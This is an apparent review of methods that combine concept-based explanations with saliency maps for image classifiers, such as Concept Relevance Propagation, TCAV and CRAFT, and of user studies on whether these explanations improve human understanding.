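# Combining concept-based explanations with saliency maps: methods and evidence on human understanding

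## Saliency maps, concepts and the ways human understanding is tested

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label to a picture, such as a bird species, a diagnosis or an age group. Most current classifiers are neural networks, and their users see the label without the reasons behind it. The most common explanation is a saliency map, an overlay that marks the areas of the image that contributed to the label. Concept-based explanations instead name or illustrate the features that the model used, such as "fur" or "red spot". Several methods now combine the two, and a smaller number of experiments test whether the combination helps people understand a model.

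*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) uses a classifier that sorts photographs of faces into age groups to illustrate the case for combining saliency maps with concept-based explanations. The classifier placed one face in the group aged 3 to 7, another in the group aged 25 to 32 and a third in the group aged 60 and over. All three saliency maps highlight the eye region, so a viewer can see that the eyes mattered each time but can only guess why they led to three different predictions. The network used quite different features for each prediction: large irises and round eyes for the youngest group, more visible white of the eye and more apparent eyebrows for the middle group, and heavy wrinkles, pronounced tear sacs and a large knobby nose for the oldest.

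The difficulty is greatest when two classes differ in a detail of the same body part. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an animal's ear. A saliency map can show that the ear matters, but not whether the network responds to a pointed ear or a round one.

### Classifiers, channels and saliency maps

An image classifier takes in an image's pixel values and returns a score for each possible class. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. The network calculates the scores in a sequence of layers, each of which turns the previous layer's output into new numbers called activations. To compute an activation, a unit in the network multiplies each of its inputs a₁, a₂, … by a weight w₁, w₂, … learned in training, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function σ. The activation is therefore σ(w₁a₁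 + w₂a₂ + …).

Most user studies of saliency maps involve convolutional networks. Each layer of such a network has many small filters and applies each one at every position of the image. The grid of activations that one filter produces is called a channel. A high activation means that the pattern the filter responds to is present at that position. For example, Achtibat and colleagues identified a channel in VGG-16, a widely used network, that responds to fur.

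A saliency map gives each pixel or region of an image a number for its contribution to the score of one class, and displays these numbers as colours. Grad-CAM features in more than half of the 68 user studies that *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed. It calculates how strongly the class score would respond to a change in each channel of the last convolutional layer, weights the channels accordingly and adds them up, which yields a coarse patch of colour. Integrated Gradients works on single pixels. It fades the image in from a blank starting point, measures at each step how sensitive the class score is to each pixel, and adds up the results into a much finer pattern.

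A saliency map gives each pixel a single number. If the colour and shape of an eye both raised the score, their contributions fall on the same pixels and the map merges them. It can also be unclear which question a map answers. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) separates "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" and from the broader "Why dog?". Fur texture may distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu but not a dog from a cat, so a person with the wrong question in mind can misread an accurate map.

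### Concepts, and local and global explanations

In this field, a concept is a feature that a network has learned to represent. The simplest assumption is that one channel encodes one concept, but often several channels encode a concept together. Researchers then treat the concept as a direction in a layer's activations, meaning a particular mixture of channels. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) computes the direction for a feature such as "yellow beak" by averaging the activations for image segments that show it and subtracting the average for segments that show other things.

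The concepts in networks of this kind have no names until people assign them after inspecting reference images, which are dataset images or crops that illustrate a concept. A name may fit only part of what a channel does. For example, one channel that Achtibat and colleagues examined responds mainly to the lettering of watermarks, but also to a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web.

A saliency map is a local explanation because it concerns one prediction for one image. A global explanation, such as a set of reference images for a channel, concerns what the model has learned in general. For the age classifier, a global explanation could show that the network has a channel for wrinkles, but not whether wrinkles affected a given prediction. A combined explanation joins the two by showing a concept and its location in the image. It typically lists the concepts that contributed most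 to the prediction, each with some reference images and a concept-specific map, a saliency map of that concept's contribution alone. Concept Relevance Propagation, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, produces these maps by tracing the class score backwards through selected channels only.

### Tasks that measure understanding

Computed measures of explanation quality are a poor guide to whether an explanation improves people's understanding. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared three saliency-map methods in an experiment with 166 participants. Guided Backpropagation had the best mathematical scores, but Grad-CAM did most to improve people's ability to judge how well the classifier performed.

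Müller divides the tasks in such experiments into two kinds. In AI-focused tasks, people judge the model, for example by predicting its output or detecting its biases. In image-focused tasks, they use the model to help them judge an image, for example to diagnose a skin lesion. Developers and safety evaluators need the skills that AI-focused tasks measure, while a doctor who consults a classifier mostly needs to get the diagnosis right.

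In forward simulation, the standard AI-focused test, people predict a model's output on new inputs. Hase and Bansal (2020) added several safeguards in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. They kept the explained examples separate from the test items, because an explanation can reveal the answer (one popular method displays the model's predicted probability). They measured how well people predicted the model's output after seeing the same examples without explanations. They balanced the test items between those the model got right and those it got wrong, since people could otherwise score well by naming the true label. They also required an answer to every item.

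For images, Colin and colleagues had participants study five pictures with the model's predictions and a saliency map, then predict its output on seven new pictures without an explanation, and repeat this process for a total of three rounds. Each participant was assigned to only one condition, because practice alone can raise later scores in a before-and-after design. Other researchers leave the explanation visible during the test and withhold only the model's answer. This makes the task easier, so scores from different studies are not directly comparable. Some researchers have also begun to replace human participants with language models. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) argues that these simulators can bypass the explanations, in which case a high score is weak evidence that a person would have learned anything.

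Tasks with the same instruction can differ in what a person must work out to succeed, which Müller calls the task's cognitive requirement. For example, Colin and colleagues asked participants for predictions in three experiments. In the one with huskies and wolves, participants had to notice that the classifier relied on the background. In the one with two plant families, they had to find out which details of a leaf separated the classes. In the one with two species of fox, they had to work out why the model confused them.

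A more direct AI-focused test is whether people can detect a model's use of a data artefact, an incidental feature of the training images, such as a border or watermark, that a model may exploit. Achtibat and colleagues trained two classifiers, one of which learned to use a thick black border around the image. Participants saw explanations for images with the border and answered yes or no to whether it had influenced the prediction. Because the other model ignored the border, the experiment could also show when participants wrongly said it had an influence. Guessing would give 50% accuracy for each model.

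Image tasks need a similar check. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. A simulated AI gave recommendations, a quarter of which were wrong. The researchers also scored the meals with wrong recommendations separately, because an average over all meals can hide over-reliance, which means accepting a model's output when it is wrong.

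### Why ratings cannot replace measured performance

Many studies instead ask people how clear an explanation is, how much they trust the model or how confident they feel. These ratings are easy to collect, but they often conflict with how well people perform. In the border experiment, participants who saw Integrated Gradients maps reported the highest confidence, about 77%, but performed worst. They recognised the border's influence in 53.7% of the cases where it existed and correctly ruled it out in 49.7% of the others, which is close to guessing. Participants who saw the combined explanation rated it lowest for clarity but had the highest accuracy.

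The meal experiment produced a similar reversal. Some explanations showed four similar meals and others listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. When the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 63% of the time with the example meals and 48% with the ingredient lists, yet most preferred and trusted the AI that gave ingredient lists. In a companion experiment, participants had to predict the AI's answer, and most favoured the example meals. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that mental effort accounts for the difference, because people have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer but can skip it and accept the recommendation when judging a meal.

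Studies outside image classification have found similar results. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, taught 189 people to choose the best age for claiming a US state pension. Participants were as satisfied with explanations that contained no new information as with useful ones, but those who received useful ones made smaller errors in the test that followed. Hase and Bansal's result is more relevant to combined explanations because they merged four types of explanation into a composite. Participants rated it among the best, but it improved their predictions of the model's behavior by a measured 3.8 percentage points on text and 0.3 on tabular data, with margins of error above ten points. The high ratings were not evidence of a real benefit, although a study of only 32 students could have missed a moderate one.

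*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people's ratings of explanations track their performance. In the study, 200 people predicted a simulated classifier's decisions on time series from explanations of controlled accuracy. Ratings tracked performance only when the explanations were fully correct. Users outside the laboratory cannot tell whether an explanation is fully correct, so ratings are not a dependable proxy for performance. Some participants predicted well but then described the wrong rule, which shows that forward simulation provides evidence of understanding but does not measure all of it. Ratings can still indicate whether people would choose to work with an explanation at all.

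### The comparisons that a combination needs

To show that combining saliency maps with concepts helps people, an experiment needs four groups: people who see no explanation, the saliency map alone, the concepts alone, or both. Suppose that participants detect a model's reliance on a black border more often with the combined explanation than with none. The map alone might have been enough if it highlighted the edges of the picture, and so might the concept's reference images if they all had black borders. The experiment shows a benefit from seeing the concept and its location together only if the group that saw both does better than the map-only and concept-only groups.

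It is also useful to control for engagement, because extra material may lead people to look harder. Colin and colleagues gave one group maps of visually conspicuous areas that had nothing to do with the model. In two of their three experiments, this group did slightly worse than the group without explanations, so the gains from real saliency maps did not come from closer attention alone.

Few studies include all four groups. Achtibat and colleagues compared their combined explanation with four kinds of saliency map but had no group that saw reference images alone. *FaCT* (2025) made the opposite comparison, asking 38 people to judge how interpretable concepts were from ten example images each, sometimes with a saliency map and sometimes without. This tests how easily people make sense of a concept, not how well they understand a model's prediction.

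### Three views of combined explanations

Researchers expect different results from these comparisons. Achtibat and colleagues argue that adding concepts improves understanding because saliency maps leave out what the model recognised. Müller's analysis of cognitive requirements supports the view that the benefit depends on whether the task requires that information. Others stress how easily people misread concept explanations. This concern is consistent with a broader finding, which *Explanation Navigator* (2026) recounts, that users' interpretations can differ from an explanation's intended meaning. The three views disagree about whether combined explanations help people detect reliance on a wrong feature, predict a model's decisions, and make better decisions about the images themselves.

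## The case for adding concepts, and how Concept Relevance Propagation works

Achtibat and colleagues begin their case for combined explanations with the fact that a network reaches a prediction through many parallel processes, while a saliency map shows only their sum. In a classifier of bird species, for example, the maps almost always mark the head or upper body, whatever the species. The classifier still distinguishes the species, so it must use differences that the maps leave out, such as the colour or texture of those body parts.

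Global explanations do not identify the concepts behind a given prediction, and a single layer may have 512 channels to consider. Some global methods test whether a model is sensitive to a concept that researchers specify in advance, but they need labelled examples of that concept and cannot reveal any others.

Some saliency methods already give every channel a score as they work back from the output to the pixels. Researchers had mostly ignored these scores, because a high score for channel 274 means little to someone who does not know that the channel responds to fur. Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) keeps the scores, and a companion method supplies reference images that show what each channel responds to. Both work on a trained network, without retraining or labelled concepts.

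A saliency map merges separate contributions because of how it is computed. The claim that people understand a model better once they see those contributions separately has to be tested empirically. It assumes that channels have meanings people can recognise and that the scores match what the network does.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

CRP extends layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a 2015 method for computing saliency maps. LRP distributes the score of one class among the pixels. It keeps the score of the class the user wants to explain, sets all other class scores to zero, and works backwards one layer at a time. The portion of the score that reaches a unit is the unit's relevance, and LRP divides this relevance among the units that feed into that unit.

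The division follows the network's own calculation. If unit i has activation aᵢ, and the weight between it and unit j in the next layer is wᵢⱼ, then i contributes zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ to j. All the contributions to j add up to zⱼ. Unit i receives the same fraction of j's relevance Rⱼ as it supplied of this sum:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

A unit usually feeds several units in the next layer, so its own relevance is the total of what comes back from all of them:

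Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rᵢ←ⱼ

For each unit j, the fractions zᵢⱼ / zⱼ add up to 1, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. This property is called conservation, and it means that the pixel values add up to the class score at the start. Each pixel's value is therefore a part of that score, and a negative value counts as evidence against the class.

The basic formula is unstable when positive and negative contributions to a unit nearly cancel, because zⱼ is then close to zero and the fractions become very large. Practical versions modify the formula, often using different rules for different parts of the network, and some of these rules conserve relevance only approximately.

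### A separate map for each concept

CRP adds one step to LRP. The user, or an automatic ranking, picks one or more channels in a layer. When the backward pass reaches that layer, CRP sets the relevance of every other channel to zero and carries the remainder on towards the pixels. In the formula, this amounts to a factor mⱼ that equals 1 for units in the chosen channels and 0 for all others:

Rᵢ←ⱼ(x | θ) = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · mⱼ · Rⱼ(x | θ)

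Here x is the image, and θ is the condition set, the list of classes and channels the user has chosen. LRP already applies such a mask at the output when it keeps only one class, and CRP can apply one in every layer. Several channels from one layer act like a logical "or", since relevance passes through any of them. Conditions in different layers act like an "and". For example, combining the class "dog" with the channel "fur" yields only the part of the "dog" score that ran through the fur channel.

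Suppose an image has three pixels, and two channels, "fur" and "eye", have relevance scores of 6 and 4. The pixels contribute 2, 1 and 0 to the fur channel, so they receive two thirds, one third and none of its relevance, or 4, 2 and 0. They contribute 0, 1 and 3 to the eye channel, so they receive none, one quarter and three quarters of its relevance, or 0, 1 and 3.

| | Left pixel | Middle pixel | Right pixel | Total |
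|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept-specific map for "fur" | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Concept-specific map for "eye" | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Ordinary saliency map | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 |

The middle and right pixels have the same value in the ordinary map. But the right pixel contributed only to the eye concept, while the middle pixel contributed to both concepts, and more to fur than to eye. A reader can't work this out from the bottom row alone, because many other pairs of maps add up to the same three numbers.

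Conservation also gives each concept a score. The values in a concept-specific map add up to the relevance of its channel, which is 6 or 4 in this example. Summing over part of the image gives the concept's importance in that part. These totals can contradict the visual impression. In one picture of a dog, the eye stands out in the ordinary saliency map, but fur contributed more to the prediction. The eye looks brighter because its relevance is concentrated in a few pixels, while fur's is spread thinly over a large area.

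### Reference images chosen by relevance

Activation maximization is the usual way to find out what a channel responds to. In its simplest form, it ranks the images in a dataset by how strongly they activate the channel and displays the top-ranked ones. Achtibat and colleagues propose Relevance Maximization (RelMax), which instead ranks the images by how relevant the channel is to a prediction.

The two rankings differ because a channel can be highly active without affecting the output. Suppose a later unit subtracts channel B's activation from channel A's and outputs zero if the result is negative. An image with activations of 10 in A and 12 in B yields zero, so no relevance flows back to either channel. An image with activations of 5 and 1 yields 4, and channel A receives relevance. Activation maximization would choose the first image to illustrate channel A, and RelMax would choose the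 second. In real networks, activation and relevance can be only weakly related. Across the units of one channel in a ResNet, average activation and average relevance had a correlation of only 0.11.

Ranking examples by relevance instead of activation can change the name a person would give a channel. Channel 350 in one layer of VGG-16 is most active for brightly coloured cars and for bananas and artichokes, which have a coarse surface pattern. It is most relevant for the classes "alligator", "limousine" and "crocodile". The network mainly uses this pattern detector to recognise reptile scales, and strong colour matters little. In the ambulance picture that activates the channel most, it ranks only 27th in its layer, with 0.8% of the relevance. In the top alligator picture, it ranks second, with 5.1%.

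RelMax also depends less than activation maximization on how researchers rank images. They can rank them by a channel's total over all positions or by its single highest value. The right choice depends on whether the concept is a widespread texture or a small object, which they do not know beforehand. For one VGG-16 channel, both versions of RelMax and the total activation selected maritime scenes, while the highest activation selected mostly the legs of long-haired dogs. Across the network's layers, the two versions of RelMax generally agreed more than the two versions of activation maximization. RelMax's reference images are therefore more stable, though not necessarily easier to understand. Achtibat and colleagues recommend looking at images selected by both methods, because activation shows the general pattern that a channel responds to and relevance shows what the network uses the channel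 for.

Because relevance refers to a class, RelMax can produce separate reference images for each class. One channel is relevant for strawberries, ambulances and hens, and the three sets of images show red fruit, red stripes and red combs. Any one set might suggest that the channel responds to an object, but together they suggest that it responds to the colour red.

Whole photographs can still mislead, since a concept may occupy only a small part of them. CRP therefore crops each reference image to the area that could have affected the channel, computes a map for the channel and blacks out areas where the map falls below a threshold, for example 40% of its highest value. Achtibat and colleagues report that one set of uncropped pictures misled them too. They focused on a red dot on a bird's head, although the channel responded to the stripes on its breast.

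### What the user sees

Fraunhofer HHI, the Berlin institute where the group works, divides the procedure into a preparatory step for the whole model and a second step for each prediction. The first step collects reference images for every channel. For VGG-16 and 50,000 images, this took 49 to 77 minutes, depending on the graphics card. The second step ranks the channels of a chosen layer by relevance and computes concept-specific maps for the most relevant ones, which took less than a second.

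The main example is a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a North American woodpecker. An ordinary saliency map marks the bird's head, mainly the black eye and a red stripe, but doesn't show how much the plumage contributed. The combined explanation lists five channels and gives each one's share of the relevance. The maps place two of them, which Achtibat and colleagues named "red spot" and "black eyes", on the head. They place two channels for dots on the torso and one for elongated dots and stripes on the wings. The dotted texture was the most relevant feature for the prediction, which would be hard to guess from the ordinary map.

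A concept atlas shows this information in one picture. The software divides the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels and adds up each concept-specific map within each patch. It then colours the patch by the concept with the highest total and overlays dots in a second colour for the concept with the second-highest. In the Flicker's atlas, "red spot" ranks second in part of the tail. The network also responded to a streak of red in the tail feathers, far from the head, where the concept is strongest.

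A composition graph shows how a concept builds on simpler ones in earlier layers. To make one, the software traces a channel's relevance back to the layer below and displays the channels that receive most of it. It then repeats the process for each of these in a separate backward pass, since a single pass would mix their contributions again. For a photograph of a bee-eater, a colourful bird, Achtibat and colleagues break down a channel they named "animal on branch". Some of the channels that feed it respond to horizontal wood and brown, knobby surfaces, and others to colourful feathers and threads. The graph applies only to this photograph, and a different animal might activate the same channel through different lower-layer channels.

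The method can also start from a suspicious part of an image. Achtibat and colleagues examined a photograph from the class "safe" in ImageNet, a large set of labelled images used to train and test classifiers. The saliency map highlighted a horizontal band across the middle, where there was a faint watermark. They ranked the channels by their relevance inside that band. According to activation maximization, the most relevant channels responded to white strokes. RelMax narrowed this down to white strokes in written characters.

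They then set the 20 most relevant channels in the band to zero, one after another, and recorded the network's confidence. The watermark had supported the prediction but was not decisive, so the network must also have recognised other features of the safe. Finally, they took one of these channels and searched for other classes in which it was highly relevant. Photographs in the classes "whistle", "mop", "screw", "mosquito net" and "can opener" had similar watermarks, and the network used them there too.

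An ordinary saliency map had already located the watermark in the first photograph. Analysing the concept linked the watermark to the other classes, where the lettering is often so faint that people overlook it. It also showed that the same channel helps the network recognise whiskers and spider's webs, so deleting the channel could damage correct predictions. Achtibat and colleagues instead suggest a correction for the affected classes only. The experts who did this work could choose regions, switch off channels and search the dataset. Their results demonstrate CRP's value as a tool for investigation, but not whether a layperson would understand a finished explanation.

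### Channels with several meanings

CRP can separate channels, but not two concepts within one channel. For example, if the VGG-16 channel for cars and coarse patterns ranks high in an explanation, its reference images may show limousines next to alligators, and the user has to work out which concept applies. The location may indicate which one, unless both features occur in the same place.

Conversely, several channels can appear to encode the same concept. Achtibat and colleagues found a group of VGG-16 channels that all responded to buttons and keys. A user might reasonably merge them, but their relevance differed. In a picture of a remote control, two channels for round buttons supported the correct class and a channel for rectangular keys counted against it. In a picture of a laptop, the signs were almost exactly reversed. A fourth channel had little relevance in either picture but was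 highly relevant for typewriter keyboards. Merging the channels would have shortened the explanation but hidden the distinction on which the prediction depended.

In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to split channels with several meanings. They assumed that each meaning reaches the channel through a different set of channels in the layer below. For the 100 images that activate a channel most, their method calculates how much each lower channel contributed to the channel's activation. It then groups images with similar contributions together, normally into two groups, and treats each group as a "virtual" channel with its own reference images. It assigns a new image to the group it resembles most. For example, the method split one ResNet channel into a part for lipstick and a part for wild boars.

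Dreyer and colleagues evaluated the groups with CLIP, a model that represents images and texts as points in a space where similar content lies close together. The reference images within each group lay closer together than when the researchers grouped them by the layer's own activations. This supports the idea that the route into a channel reveals its meaning. However, the evaluation did not involve people, and the researchers leave human feedback to future work. Users of a combined explanation would also have more concepts to read, even if each was easier to interpret.

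How often the problem arises depends on the network. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) compared several popular image classifiers and found that channels in small networks tended to have more meanings each. Vision transformers, a newer design that does not rely on convolutional filters, had less clear concepts than ResNets. Achtibat and colleagues had described CRP as suitable for almost any model, but it was not yet available for vision transformers in January 2025, so the researchers had to approximate its maps with enlarged, coarser ones.

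### Who names the concept

Even when a channel has a single meaning, a person still has to recognise it. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that names are often subjective and that people can misinterpret what a channel does. They published several explanations that they found hard to read themselves. For a koala, four of the five leading channels were located on the face, but the reference images did not show whether some of them responded to the fur or to the eye. For a gray catbird, the problem was that all the reference images in the dataset showed birds, and whole birds have too many features in common for one to stand out. More varied reference images can help. The researchers found the names "red spot" and "dots" for the Flicker much more easily after they added pictures from ImageNet.

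In the group's experiment with the black border, participants were given a name for each concept. A program called MILAN, which describes sets of images in words, suggested the names, and the researchers refined them where necessary. The result therefore applies to explanations with names that experts had checked, not to reference images alone.

SemanticLens, introduced by Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, automates the naming. For each channel, it takes about 30 images that activate the channel strongly and uses CRP to crop them to the relevant part. A model such as CLIP converts each crop into a vector, and the average of these vectors represents the channel. SemanticLens also represents each name on a list of candidates as a vector and assigns the closest name to the channel, or none if no name fits better than an empty text. Because it selects images by activation rather than relevance,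 the names may describe what activates a channel more than what the network uses it for.

Since channels and texts share one space, users can also search a network for a concept. A search for "watermark" in a ResNet found the channels that respond to watermarks and other overlaid text. Earlier researchers had found such channels largely by chance. A search for "person" led to a channel for dark skin, which the network also used to recognise steel drums.

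Automatic naming still depends on human judgement, because people have to write the list of names, and concepts missing from it remain unnamed. When Dreyer and colleagues examined the class "ox", they had to inspect the unnamed channels by hand to discover that the network relied on palm trees, watermarks and Indian people, all of which often appear in the training pictures of oxen. The names can also be inconsistent. Their paper describes channel 179 in one layer as responding to long-furred animals on grass, and later lists the same channel number under "Indian person". This may be an error, or the channel may have two meanings, but a user who saw only one of the names would have no reason to suspect the other.

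More than 200 people helped test the measures that accompany SemanticLens by judging how clear a set of reference images was, how similar two concepts were and whether a set contained several meanings. The computed measures correlated with these judgements at above 0.74, so developers can use them to flag channels that people are likely to find confusing. However, the test concerned the coherence of the images, and people can agree on a clear theme that is not the feature the network responds to.

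### Do relevance scores reflect what the network uses?

LRP and CRP explain a prediction the network has already made by dividing up its output score according to a fixed rule. They do not test what the network would have predicted without a given concept. Achtibat and colleagues therefore checked the relevance scores by switching channels off. For each of 250 images that VGG-16 classified with confidence, they ranked the 512 channels of its last convolutional layer by relevance and set them to zero one by one.

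When the researchers switched off the most relevant channels first, the output for the predicted class fell by 85% after 14 channels and by 95% after 20. The network remained confident until only a few channels were left when they started with the least relevant. The ranking clearly separates channels that matter for a prediction from those that do not, and it also worked between layers. The researchers could switch off every channel in a ResNet layer that received less than 1% of the relevance on average and still retain over 80% of the confidence, because connections in the network bypass that layer.

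The size of a score is harder to interpret than its rank. On average, 58 channels accounted for 85% of the relevance in the VGG-16 layer, but removing only 14 lowered the output by 85%. A relevance score of 5% therefore does not mean that removing the concept would lower the output by 5%. The experiment also did not test the maps, because it removed whole channels rather than the areas of the image that CRP had marked. Setting many channels to zero also puts the network in a state that did not occur in training, which may account for part of the drop.

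Changing the image avoids this last problem. Dreyer and colleagues used an image generator to create pictures with an Indian person, a palm tree or a cart but no ox, and compared the network's "ox" scores for these pictures with its scores for real oxen. When a picture had only one of these features, its score was easy to tell apart from those of real oxen. When pictures had all three, "ox" was among the network's top five predictions for more than half of them. The concepts identified with SemanticLens and CRP did influence the network, but only a combination of them brought it close to an error.

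A test on a skin cancer classifier showed that such a list can be correct about each concept and still understate how much the model depends on a feature. SemanticLens identified channels for rulers, sticking plasters and reddened skin, none of which should affect a diagnosis. CRP showed that the network relied heavily on plasters and red skin as signs that a lesion was not melanoma. When the researchers removed 40 of the layer's 512 channels, accuracy on clean images rose slightly, but a red tint still lowered accuracy on the non-melanoma images by more than 20%. Evidently, red skin also influenced the classifier through channels that nobody had labelled as red skin. Only retraining with plasters, rulers and red tints added to random images made the network much less sensitive to them.

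### Reading dozens of concepts at once

If 58 channels carry 85% of the relevance, an explanation with four or five concepts leaves out most of the relevance. In Achtibat and colleagues' tabby cat example, the top concept held 5.8% of the relevance, so the top five held at most 29%. But a complete list would be too long to study for every image.

*Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges that explanations of this kind can overwhelm people, and proposes showing how a prediction differs from the usual ones. Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX) records the relevance of every concept for each training image of a class and looks for clusters. The centre of each cluster is a prototype, a typical way the network recognises that class. Flamingos, for example, have different prototypes for different distances and camera angles. For a new image,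 PCX finds the closest prototype and subtracts its concept scores from those of the new prediction.

The result is a short list of differences. For one picture of a flamingo, the network used the "feather" concept about as much as usual, the colour red less and water more. PCX can also flag predictions that are far from every prototype, so people need to examine only the unusual cases.

The approach relies on the network's usual predictions being sound. When Dreyer and colleagues inspected the prototypes of ImageNet classifiers, they found one for tigers in the class "tiger cat" and one for buses in the class "passenger car", both caused by wrong labels. Other prototypes combined cats with buckets, or lynxes with the fences in front of them. If a network recognised a lynx by the fence, its prediction would closely match such a prototype, and PCX would not flag it as unusual. Someone still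 has to check whether each prototype's concepts are good reasons for the prediction. There are far fewer prototypes than images, but examining them requires the same ability to interpret concepts as reading a single CRP explanation.

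## Other methods that show both a concept and its location

CRP takes its concepts from a network's channels, so its users have to work out what those channels encode. Other methods take their concepts from examples that people collect, from patterns that an algorithm finds in the activations, or from a language model's description of a class. Some of their maps show where the network detected a concept, whether or not it affected the prediction, while others show only what raised the class score.

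### Concepts that the user defines

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which lets a user test any concept that a set of pictures can illustrate. To test "striped", the user might collect 30 pictures of striped objects from a search engine, along with a set of random pictures. The user runs both sets through the network, records the activations in one layer and trains a linear classifier to separate them. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, v, represents "striped".

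TCAV then calculates how the score for a class such as "zebra" would change if a picture's activations shifted slightly in this direction. If h is the function that turns the layer's activations a into the class score, the sensitivity for picture x is

S(x) = ∇h(a) · v

where ∇h(a) lists how strongly the score responds to each activation. A positive value means that slightly more of "striped" would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures with a positive value. Since even a meaningless set of pictures yields some direction, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures. They reject a concept if its scores do not differ reliably from 0.5.

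TCAV works on a trained network, but it produces one score for a whole class and doesn't locate the concept in an image. The score can only be shown beside a saliency map, so the user has to guess whether the highlighted area contains the concept. The score also doesn't measure the size of the concept's effect. De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Visual-TCAV* that "grass" and "dimples" could have the same TCAV score for the class "golf ball" even if one contributed far more than the other.

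Visual-TCAV adds both a location and a contribution for each picture. Like ConEx, it finds the concept's direction as a difference of averages, here between the examples and the random pictures. Averaging this direction over all positions leaves one weight pᵢ for each channel, which expresses how closely channel i is associated with the concept. If Fᵢ is the grid of activations that channel i produces for a new picture, the map is

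M = max(0, Σᵢ pᵢFᵢ)

This formula does not include the class score, so the map is the same for every class and shows only where the network detected the concept. To estimate how much the concept contributes to a class, De Santis and colleagues apply Integrated Gradients to the layer's activations instead of the pixels. They keep the positive values, weight them by the channel weights and the map, and add them up. In one picture, the network misclassified an ox as a dalmatian, and the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian score.

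Visual-TCAV was tested on small networks trained to recognise cucumbers, taxis and zebras. In some training sets, many pictures also contained a coloured square with a letter that identified the class. The change in accuracy when the squares in the test pictures were swapped showed how much each network relied on them. TCAV gave high scores to both objects and squares, while Visual-TCAV's contributions followed the changes in accuracy much more closely. The network whose training pictures all had squares classified any picture without the cucumber or taxi square as a zebra. Visual-TCAV correctly gave the zebra square almost no weight, but its map could not show the real reason for the zebra label, the absence of the other two squares, because it only marks concepts that are present.

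Visual-TCAV's contributions also overlap, for example between "car" and "wheel", so their sum does not reveal how much of the prediction is still unexplained.

### Concepts that an algorithm finds

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) presents Automated Concept-based Explanations (ACE), a method that finds candidate concepts without a person suggesting them. ACE cuts about 50 pictures of a class into segments at three scales to capture textures, parts and whole objects. It then enlarges each segment to the network's input size, groups segments with similar activations and discards outliers. Each group provides the examples used to compute a TCAV score.

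For police vans, the tyres and the police logo were among the most important concepts, while asphalt was unimportant. For the class "basketball", the players' jerseys mattered more than the ball. The researchers inspected 50 training pictures and found a jersey in 48.

ACE explains a class rather than a single prediction. It shows where each concept occurred in the reference images but does not locate them in a new image. For some classes, the arrangement of the concepts may matter little. Ghorbani and colleagues pasted segments of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank background, and for 20 of the 100 classes they examined, the network recognised more than 80% of these images.

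However, stretching the segments and filling in the area around them can distort the activations. ACE also assigns each segment to a single group, even if it contains several features.

### CRAFT: concepts as parts of an activation

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a network labelled "shovel". The method identifies "dirt" and "ski pants" as the two most influential concepts and marks where the network detected each one. People in pictures of shovels often wear ski pants to clear snow from a driveway, and the network apparently mistook the spacesuit's trousers for ski pants.

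To find the concepts for a class, CRAFT collects pictures that the network assigned to it, whether or not the network was right. It takes random crops from these pictures and enlarges them, which avoids the need to fill in a background. The activations of each crop, averaged over all positions, form one row of a table A. CRAFT approximates this table as the product of two smaller tables without negative numbers:

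A ≈ UWᵀ, with U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0

Each column of W represents a concept as a mixture of channels. Each row of U gives the amount of every concept in one crop. An algorithm adjusts both tables to minimize the squared differences between A and UWᵀ. Fel and colleagues used 25 concepts for each class.

Suppose a layer has three channels, and "dirt" is the mixture (2, 1, 0) while "trousers" is (0, 0, 2). A crop with activations (4, 2, 2) then contains two units of dirt and one of trousers, so its row in U is (2, 1). Amounts cannot be negative, so concepts cannot cancel each other out. The crops with the most of a concept serve as its reference images. For a new picture, CRAFT keeps W fixed and calculates the amounts that best fit the picture's activations.

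#### Splitting a concept into sub-concepts

Late layers tend to blend different features of a class, because the network has to bring all pictures of that class together before it can separate them from others. A concept from such a layer may therefore look like a jumble. CRAFT can take the 10% of crops that contain the most of this concept and factorise their activations in an earlier layer, where the features are still separate. This produces sub-concepts with their own reference images. These sub-concepts describe a whole set of crops, whereas CRP's composition graphs trace a concept back through the layers for one picture.

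#### Measuring importance

CRAFT estimates a concept's importance by varying the amounts in U and recording how the class score changes. It multiplies the amount of each concept i by a random number Mᵢ between 0 and 1, reconstructs the activations and passes them through the rest of the network, h. The output is Y = h((U ⊙ M)Wᵀ), where ⊙ means that each amount is multiplied by its own random number. The concept's importance is its total Sobol index, a measure from sensitivity analysis:

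Sᵢ = E₍other M₎[Var₍Mᵢ₎(Y)] / Var(Y)

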